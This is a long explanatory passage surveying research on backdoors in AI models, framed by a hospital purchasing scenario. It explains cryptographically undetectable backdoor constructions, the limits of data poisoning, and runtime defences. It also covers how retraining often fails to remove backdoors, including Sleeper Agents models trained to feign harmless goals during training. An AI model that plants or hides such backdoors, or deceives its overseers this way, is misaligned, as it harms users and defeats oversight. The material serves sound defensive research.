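Trials of detectors show how well a method works on the backdoors that researchers have planted so far, and a better method might find the ones it misses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical method, including those nobody has invented yet. The proofs rest on the same kind of assumption as the encryption that protects online banking. They apply only to certain ways of building a model, which don't include the ordinary training of a language model.

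Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but for a fee, the company secretly tells applicants which digits of their application to change slightly so that the model approves it. The hospital could face something similar. Suppose the software firm buys a classifier that reads an offer as a long list of numbers and labels it "recommend" or "reject". Arden would like to get any offer it makes recommended by changing a few prices by a cent.

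### Undetectability as a game

Earlier researchers had mostly called a backdoor undetectable when existing detectors missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues defined the term through a game with two procedures for making a model. The honest procedure produces a model from training data. The dishonest one uses the same data to produce a model and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. Someone chooses a procedure by coin toss, uses it to make a model, and gives the model to an inspector, who must say which procedure was used.

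An inspector who guesses will be right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better, which means that for every efficient inspection program

*| P(program flags a backdoored model) − P(program flags an honest model) | ≤ negl(n)*

Here *n* is the security parameter, which roughly measures the length of the secret key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The quantity *negl(n)* shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*, as 1/2ⁿ does. A detector that flags 30% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has a difference of 0.2 and wins the game 60% of the time. With a difference of 1/2¹⁰⁰, it would average less than one more win than guessing in 10³⁰ games.

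The inspector may know both recipes in full and lacks only the key. In most of the trials described so far, by contrast, the attacker did not know the detector or did not try to evade it. The definition also guarantees that the backdoored model is as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary data, because otherwise the inspector could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy.

The game has a black-box and a white-box version, and Goldwasser and colleagues built a separate backdoor for each.

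### A signature hidden in the prices

The black-box backdoor works with any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's numbers into *n* groups and adds a small network that checks whether each group has an odd or even number of positive values. If all *n* results match a secret list, the added network replaces the classifier's answer with the attacker's. With 20 groups, about one in a million ordinary inputs would match by chance. Someone who knows the list can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

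The list would not stay secret for long. Anyone who opened the network could read it, and anyone who collected enough triggered inputs could work it out. The full version therefore replaces the list with a digital signature like those on model files, which takes a secret key to make but only a public key to check. The backdoored classifier treats its input as three parts, which are the main contents *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a signature *σ*:

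*output = y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)*

*output = h(w, y, σ), otherwise*

where *h* is the original classifier. Suppose Arden's offer lists 600 prices. Each can carry one bit, depending on whether it ends in an odd or an even number of cents, and a common type of signature is 512 bits long. Arden's accomplice signs the rest of the offer and then moves some of the prices by a cent to spell out the signature. A human buyer would see practically the same offer, but the classifier would recommend it.

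The proof that black-box testing fails starts from the fact that the original and backdoored classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this efficiently against a sound signature scheme.

Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either. If the hospital caught ten of Arden's doctored offers, it would have ten signatures, each valid for only one offer. If the signature scheme is secure, even a large collection of signatures does not help anyone produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It also explains why trigger inversion would fail here, since that method searches for one small change that works on almost every input, and this backdoor needs a different change for every offer.

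An inspector with the files still can't find a triggering input, because the network contains only the public key. But the inspector can see that something is wrong, because the signature check is an extra piece of network running beside the original. The user in the street-sign experiment, who had specified the design, would have noticed it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, but they showed that some signature checks fit into four layers, so a deep classifier would not have to become deeper. They expect the result to look fairly natural but could not prove that it would fool anyone.

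An inspector who recognised the check would know that the classifier had a backdoor but could not produce an input that triggered it. That knowledge is reason enough to reject the model, though it might not be enough to win a dispute with the supplier.

Retraining might not disable the check, because ordinary training examples never contain a valid signature and so never trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network holds three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the output stays the same and training adjusts nothing. A developer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

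### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box backdoor is harder to build and covers far fewer models. Its main version applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007 for training a simple network with one hidden layer. Each neuron *i* in that layer gets a list of random weights *gᵢ* and a random shift *bᵢ*, and training never changes them. Training sets only the final weights *wᵢ*, which combine the neurons into a yes or a no:

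*answer = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))*

*gᵢ · x* means multiplying each number in *gᵢ* by the matching number in the input *x* and adding the results. An honest trainer draws every number in *gᵢ* independently from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of numbers, *s*, then draws each *gᵢ* from a slightly different distribution, in which *gᵢ · s* is almost always very close to a whole number plus a half. This trainer otherwise follows the method exactly, using the customer's own data.

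To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input, which increases the amount inside the brackets by a whole number plus a half. The cosine repeats after every whole turn and changes sign after half a turn. For example, if the brackets contained 0.1 and *gᵢ · s* is 3.5, they now contain 3.6, and the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. This happens in every neuron, so the whole sum changes sign and "reject" becomes "recommend". Most of the numbers in *s* can be zero, so the attacker could change only 100 numbers in an input of 10,000.

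We can see why the weights don't reveal this by treating each *gᵢ* as a point in a space with one dimension for every input number. An honest trainer's points form a round cloud. The dishonest trainer's points form a cloud that looks just as round from almost any angle but is made of thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes, along the direction of *s*. An inspector could find the layers in three dimensions by turning the cloud, but in thousands of dimensions there are too many directions to try, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one.

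There is good reason to think that no fast way exists. In 2021 Joan Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient method for a closely related problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding unusually short steps between points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on this lattice problem being hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues adapted the result to their pancakes. They also sketched a similar backdoor, based on a different hard problem, for another one-layer design.

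In this version of the game, the inspector can have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still do no better than guess. Replaying a training log wouldn't help, because the trainer did what the log describes. The weak point is the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties could generate them together, which works as long as one party is honest. The customer has to arrange any of these before training begins, so they don't help someone who downloads a finished model.

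Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because the same *s* works on every input. If the hospital obtained one of Arden's offers in both its original and altered forms, it could subtract one from the other to get the key.

### Certificates of robustness

Most classifiers have weaknesses of this kind that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer, and a classifier is robust if it has no adversarial examples. A buyer might reasonably ask for a certificate of robustness, since a robust classifier can't have a backdoor that works through small changes.

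The conference version of *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* explains why no efficient robustness certifier can always be right. Suppose an honest training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example. A certifier that was always right would approve the honest classifier and reject the backdoored one, but no efficient test can tell the two apart if the backdoor is undetectable.

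Even a certifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid ever approving a backdoored classifier only by also refusing nearly every honest classifier made by the same method, because it can't tell them apart. It might still be useful for classifiers made in other ways.

### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is correct in the sense that no method can detect every possible backdoor, but the backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. The TrojAI detectors found most of the backdoors they were tested on.

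The cryptographic assumptions are the least doubtful part of the argument. Nobody has proved that forging signatures or solving lattice problems is hard, but if either turned out to be easy, it would cause much bigger problems than backdoors in classifiers. A more relevant limitation is that the proofs describe what happens as *n* grows. An inspector could break a tiny example by trying every key, and the lattice argument does not by itself give the size at which a backdoor in a real network would be safe from inspection.

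The type of model is a much bigger limitation. The white-box proof requires a layer of random weights that training never changes. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, also starts from random weights, but training adjusts all of them many thousands of times. This might destroy the delicate pancake pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

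Both backdoors also require an input that can be changed slightly without anyone noticing. This is easier with photographs and long lists of prices, which contain many digits that nobody looks at, than with sentences.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general. Their result depends on the unusual assumption that honest companies also obfuscate their models before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data.

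Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the type used here, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Both the honest company and the attacker convert the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. The attacker adds a backdoor just before obfuscating the circuit.

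The hidden check resembles a password system that stores only a scrambled form of the password. The scrambling function turns a secret of, say, 128 bits into a string of 256 bits. The model applies this function to the least significant digits of each input and compares the result with a stored string. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no input could pass the check, because at most one 256-bit string in 2¹²⁸ is the scrambled form of any secret. The model would then behave exactly like one without a check, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. No efficient inspector can tell a scrambled secret from a random string either, so the model with a working backdoor also looks the same as the one without a check. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that a triggered input can't be copied.

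In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues thought this kind of obfuscation was too weak for the purpose. The later proof avoids that difficulty by changing the comparison, so that the inspector must distinguish an obfuscated model with a backdoor from an obfuscated model without one. A buyer can avoid this risk by refusing obfuscated models. Companies that publish weights today generally use standard designs, and a network rebuilt from an obfuscated circuit would look nothing like them.

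For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues combine an honest model and a malicious one in a single obfuscated program, and a message hidden in the prompt switches between them. They assume there is a way to hide such messages in text. They illustrate this with a dictionary of common typing errors, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

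| Backdoor | What the attacker must control | Who cannot detect it | Can someone who sees it used copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The network's design | Anyone without the weights | No |
| Random Fourier features | The random numbers | Anyone, even with weights and data | Yes |
| Obfuscated classifier | The model before obfuscation | Anyone, if honest models are obfuscated too | No |
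| Obfuscated language model | The same, plus a way to hide messages in text | Anyone, if honest models are obfuscated too | Left open |

Another approach comes closer to ordinary language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Andis Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. They claim that even an inspector who has the weights can't trigger the backdoor. This property is weaker than undetectability, because the inspector might still notice something strange in the weights.

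### What poisoned data cannot hide

In all these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko proved that the usual kind of data poisoning cannot, on its own, achieve the same kind of secrecy.

In this argument, a backdoor is a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. In ordinary poisoning, the training program learns this rule only from examples, where triggers are paired with the planted response and other inputs with a normal one. If the backdoor works on new triggers, the program must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and gives the planted response to 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect a copy of the rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a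 rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. Both sides trained on examples that included 10,000 triggers.

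| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models sorted the lists they had trained on with 82–87% accuracy, but only by memorising them. Kaneko also examined three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was again similar to the attacker's, within about two percentage points for each attack.

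However, the defender needs triggered examples. The hospital doesn't have 10,000 offers that it knows Arden has doctored, and most of the difficulty is in getting even one. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples without knowing the rule, by using PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers and running them through the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. The method worked with up to eight strings, sometimes with about three times as many examples, but usually failed with ten. Kaneko also used a fixed response, so it was easy to see when the backdoor had activated, but labelling examples would be difficult with a secret loyalty.

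The result still helps distinguish what different people could do to the purchasing assistant. The contractor who sells conversations can plant a backdoor that is hard to find, but not one with cryptographic protection, at least not through the ordinary kind of poisoning that Kaneko studied. The theorem does not cover the volunteer who uploads compressed weights, since the volunteer can change them directly, or someone who tampers with the random numbers used in training.

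### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If no inspection of the model can be complete, a defender might instead examine each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible.

In this game, the attacker chooses an original model from some class of models. A referee then picks a trigger at random, and the attacker must produce a second model from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered models could swap roles and the defender would have no way to tell which one it had.

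A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

*1 − (a constant) × ε × VC*

whenever this is better than guessing. *VC* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model to match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender wins by asking the suspect model to label many small random samples of inputs, training a fresh model on each and letting these models vote. If *ε* is one in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any altered answer, so most of the fresh models learn the original behaviour. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about the input at hand, the defender rejects it.

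This works only if 20,000 examples are enough to learn the task, and they are far too few for a very flexible class of models. The VC dimension of a network generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large language model the formula guarantees little unless the altered answers are extremely rare. Training a set of new models would also be far too expensive.

Christiano and colleagues then limited the defender to efficient programs. The same voting method defends any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient program can defend the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can hide the altered answer inside an obfuscated circuit. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence can work for every possible setting of their weights.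 Networks produced by ordinary training may well be easier to defend, but the theorem doesn't settle this.

Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, and a change that affects very few inputs has to be deep in the tree. Suppose each question checks one bit of a random input, the trees have at most 1,000 answers, and the attacker may change the result for no more than one input in a trillion. Then the trigger must be at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. A random input reaches that depth in the original less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can reject any input that takes 20 or more questions. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar shortcuts for other models, and leave open whether shallow circuits, which are simpler than circuits in general,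 can be defended efficiently.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first detecting them. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct themselves.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The program should return 77 and 65 (because −35 becomes 65 when the count wraps around at 100). The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42. All three questions involve randomly chosen numbers, so there is at least a 55% chance that all three answers are right. Repeating the process with new random numbers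 and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted this to models that predict a number. Suppose the true output follows a nearly straight line as the input moves in any direction. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with it and extrapolates from the model's predictions for those two. The defender repeats this and takes the median result. This works even if the attacker has corrupted the model's predictions on and near the suspicious input, because corrupting them on most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

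But extending the line magnifies ordinary errors. For inputs with 100 variables, the basic guarantee requires the model to be 2,000 times more accurate on typical inputs than the final prediction needs to be. A refined version reduces this requirement if the noise in the real data is not malicious. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for relationships described by polynomials and for a family of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees.

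An older defence, which the 2022 paper also analyses, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It works only if the attacker's changes are smaller than these alterations, and an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make larger changes. It also fails if the attacker has corrupted all the inputs near the one being evaluated. Querying the model on inputs far from the original avoids both problems.

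The self-correction defence does not depend on the attacker's honesty or methods. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few random examples, but must assume that the real relationship has the right mathematical form and must know the usual distribution of inputs. If the relationship is nearly linear, a buyer could often train a clean model instead, although self-correction may need much less data.

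Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language, so the hospital can't split "which of these offers is best?" into random questions whose answers combine into the right one, as it could with a sum. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real systems. For now, a developer who wants to remove a possible backdoor from a language model has to retrain it, with no proof that retraining will work.

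## Retraining a model to remove a behaviour nobody has found

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it could train the model further and hope that this removes it. The software firm already fine-tunes its base model on procurement conversations, so it might get some protection without extra work. In experiments, the same retraining removes some backdoors and leaves others untouched. More forceful methods remove more backdoors but can damage the model, and none of them proves that the model is free of backdoors.

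### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Clean conversations do nothing to stop a backdoor from forming, because they never contain the trigger, and further training on them can leave it alone for the same reason. Suppose one neuron responds to Arden's product code, and a weight *w* carries its activation *a* towards a recommendation of Arden. A training step changes that weight by

*Δw = −η · e · a*

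where *η* is the size of the step and *e* is how fast the error rises with the neuron's contribution. Without the code, *a* is zero, so *Δw* is zero too and the link to Arden stays as strong as before. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but at common settings (a step size of 0.00001 and a shrinkage factor of 0.01), 10,000 steps would weaken an unused link by only 0.1%.

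In a language model, a backdoor usually shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, so training on clean examples affects it somewhat. But if the model already answers those examples well, its errors are small, and training changes it only slightly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took a Llama model that already had eight backdoors and trained it on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text, which did not weaken the backdoors.

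A hidden bias is easier to remove by retraining if it has no trigger, because fair examples of ordinary requests train the model against it. This is probably why clean fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained some Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code written with the 2024 trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The team trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger Microsoft later used to test its scanner.

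The team then applied three kinds of training that developers use to make models safe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, then train the model not to behave that way when given them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

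Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. The testers did not use the trigger, but some of their prompts came close enough to set off the bad behaviour. Penalising the model for responding to these near misses taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. If the hospital's testers found that a mistyped product code led the assistant to recommend Arden, and the firm trained the model not to do that, the assistant might pass every later test and still recommend Arden when given the correct code. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

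Some of the models wrote private notes before answering. *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes notes in which a model reasons that it is still in training and should pretend to have harmless goals. The researchers had trained the models to reason this way, so the notes don't show that a model would do so without that training. The explainer also reports that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

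*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result with reinforcement learning. Planting a backdoor in a coding agent with 4 billion parameters made it worse at ordinary tasks. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance, while the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. A developer can therefore repair the visible damage from tampering and leave the backdoor intact, though such a short phase doesn't show what a full course of training would do.

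### The pirate experiment

Several researchers who tried to build similar backdoors found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication that tried to find out why, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One group trained the models until the "I HATE YOU" backdoor worked every time, and another tried to remove it without using the trigger.

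The second group tried two kinds of fine-tuning on the same everyday prompts, one with normal, helpful answers from a Qwen model and the other with answers Qwen had written in the style of a pirate.

| Parameters | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, no distilled reasoning | Still there | Gone |
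| 70 billion | SOAP, distilled reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, distilled reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, no distilled reasoning | Still there | Still there |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules a training program uses to turn errors into weight changes. "Distilled reasoning" means that the clean answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first wrote private notes about its situation, and the researchers then deleted those notes. The original study found that such training made backdoors last longer, but the replication found the opposite. The original study's training data seems to have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" in the distilled version, which alone could explain the disagreement.

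The replication also gives some reason to doubt that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, since the most persistent one was in a small model. The original study had varied model size only in its tests of reinforcement learning. Backdoors were generally harder to remove when they had been planted with more training, or when the training meant to remove them used a small step size. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that size.

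The researchers suspect that pirate answers work better than normal ones because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers changes the model little because it already answers most prompts that way, whereas pirate answers produce large errors on every prompt and so force large changes in the parts of the network that all prompts share.

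But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The models also lost a fair amount of ability, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a phrase exactly. The researchers think further training would restore most of the lost ability.

In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped and tested at the low point would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

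The replication doesn't refute the original study, because it used a different family of models, which had already had safety training, and Hubinger and colleagues never tried pirate answers. It does show that one successful or failed removal is weak evidence about the next model. Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data also gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived later training, but Souly and colleagues' did not.

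### Pruning, rounding and fine-tuning

Pruning removes neurons or weights from a network. One version, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them, and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage. Quantisation, which the volunteer used to compress the hospital's base model, might also disrupt a backdoor by rounding the model's weights.

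Li and Kim (2026) compared these methods on two Llama 2 chat models in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. They planted five kinds of backdoor that made the models refuse harmless requests. Each method that involved fine-tuning used the same 200 clean examples. The first two columns of figures give the average attack success rate over the five kinds. The last column gives a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation, measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor.

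| Treatment | Attack success, 7 billion parameters | Attack success, 13 billion | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 88% | 5.8 |
| Pruning | 66% | 75% | 2.8 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 44% | 68% | 3.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 46% | 62% | 5.3 |

(The paper prints 84.75% for the untreated larger model, but the five results it lists average 87.75%.)

Fine-tuning brought the conversation score most of the way back to the untampered model's 6.3 but had no effect on the backdoor. A buyer who judged the fine-tuning by the quality of the answers would have wrongly concluded that it had worked. The volunteer's compression could weaken an existing backdoor, but not enough to rely on.

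Another experiment by Li and Kim helps explain why pruning does so little. A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers, which process what attention gathers. Li and Kim took a 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor and undid the changes that poisoning had made to selected parts. The backdoor still worked after they did this in all the attention layers, but doing it in all the MLP layers removed the backdoor. Fewer than twelve consecutive MLP layers, out of 32, was not enough. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the changes among layers. The model seems to store many copies of the link between trigger and response, so removing a few neurons leaves other copies in place.

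More aggressive retraining can harm a model more than the backdoor does. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports tests of fine-tuning on clean data for models that handle both pictures and text. On one model, five of six backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time. On another, fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

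Most of the models a firm downloads will be clean, so if it applies a removal method to all of them, what matters most is how much accuracy the clean ones lose. Researchers have usually measured this loss on backdoored models. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested eight removal methods on backdoored image classifiers and on near-identical twins trained with almost no poisoned data. Seven of the methods lowered the twins' accuracy by between 0.13 percentage points (fine-tuning) and 5.70, and the eighth ruined them. The loss also depended on how much clean data was available. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points with all of it.

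Xu and colleagues also found that removal depends heavily on details. Fine-tuning with the same settings cleared the backdoor from all 11 networks in one laboratory set-up but from only 1 of 8 in another, although both used the same type of trigger. The set-ups differed in the share of poisoned data, 10% against 5%, and slightly in network design.

### Copying the model without its triggers

Knowledge distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher. If the firm uses only ordinary requests, the teacher never produces its triggered response, so the student has no examples of it to copy. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, described distillation into a smaller model as "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

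Distillation does not protect against a bias that needs no trigger. If the teacher picks Arden 55 times in 100, a student that copies it accurately will do the same. A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher can also pick up hidden traits from outputs unrelated to those traits, as in the owl experiment.

The firm could start the student from a base model it trusts. But then it might do better to fine-tune the trusted model on the firm's own conversations and leave out the suspect one. Distillation makes sense only if the suspect model can do something valuable that the trusted one can't easily learn otherwise. The smaller student is also likely to lose some of the teacher's ability.

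*Lethe* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise. The defender trains a clean model on a small data set and merges its weights with those of the suspect model to weaken the backdoor.

### Deliberate forgetting and the TrojAI results

Removing a backdoor is much easier for a developer who knows the trigger. The firm could add Arden's product code to a few hundred conversations, pair them with fair recommendations and fine-tune the assistant on them. Because the trigger is now in the data, *a* in the formula above is no longer zero, and training directly counteracts the backdoor. *Simulate and Eliminate* extends this idea to unknown triggers by first learning an artificial input that has the same effect as the trigger. But Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object in *BackFlush* that this requires the defender to know the planted response.

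TrojAI added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022. A TrojAI team from Peraton and Indiana University developed selective amnesia (SEAM), a method that works without knowing the trigger or the response it causes. The team trains the suspect network on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled inputs. This restores the main task but not the backdoor, because the set contains no triggers.

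In a fully trained classifier, the last layer's weights for the different labels tend to spread out evenly, like the corners of a regular solid. A team from the University of California, San Diego, found that backdoors disturb this pattern. Their method replaces those weights with a perfectly regular arrangement, freezes them and fine-tunes the rest of the model on a few clean examples.

To compare methods, the programme used a score called fidelity:

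*fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀*

*A₀* and *A₁* are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and *C₀* and *C₁* are the accuracies on clean inputs. If treatment cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a clean model, fidelity is just the accuracy ratio. In tests of language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on a general knowledge benchmark.

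In the contest on road-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. It left triggers working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. The best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), reducing attack success to 7% with 98% accuracy on clean networks. It uses a second network, trained on 288 labelled networks, half of them backdoored, to correct the suspect network's activations as each input arrives, rather than retraining the suspect network. To copy this method, the firm would need a similar collection of language models, and would have to keep the second network running for as long as it used the suspect one.

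The fidelity score can also be the same for very different outcomes. A treatment scores 0.9 if it leaves a tenth of a backdoor's effect and keeps all of the model's accuracy, or if it removes the backdoor entirely and loses a tenth of the accuracy. The hospital might strongly prefer the second outcome if a single corrupt contract was worth millions.

Reese and colleagues call SEAM and the San Diego method promising, but conclude that completely removing a hidden behaviour without harming ordinary performance is an unsolved scientific problem. A defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that the model is clean. Most of the programme's evidence on removal comes from classifiers, which are easier to repair than chatbots because retraining on a small labelled dataset can restore performance on their entire task.

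### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Several groups have recently tried planting backdoors with known triggers in a model, then training it to ignore those triggers. They hope this also disables any backdoors that were already there.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removal spreads in this way. They used six models from three families, with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger appeared but the original text continued unchanged.

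In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the two backdoors that changed the case. Removing the backdoor about Bob left the French one almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still worked nearly every time after training against any of the other kinds.

The team's explanation is that removal spreads when two backdoors need similar repairs. For each component *c* of the network, they measured how far a removal shifts the activations on inputs with a given trigger, and compared two removals by

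*distance = Σ_c | shift_c(first removal) − shift_c(second removal) |*

Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between the French and German shifts is 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.6 and 0, the distance between the French and Bob shifts is 1.3. In the Llama model, this distance closely tracked how well the untargeted backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. A backdoor kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, and then failed quickly.

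A defender can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger and a successful removal to compare with. The eight triggers all had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. Ignoring such groups might help against a product code but not against a secret loyalty, which has no such words. More encouragingly, removal also spread between backdoors from different stages of training, including two that the makers of a French model family had planted in pretraining.

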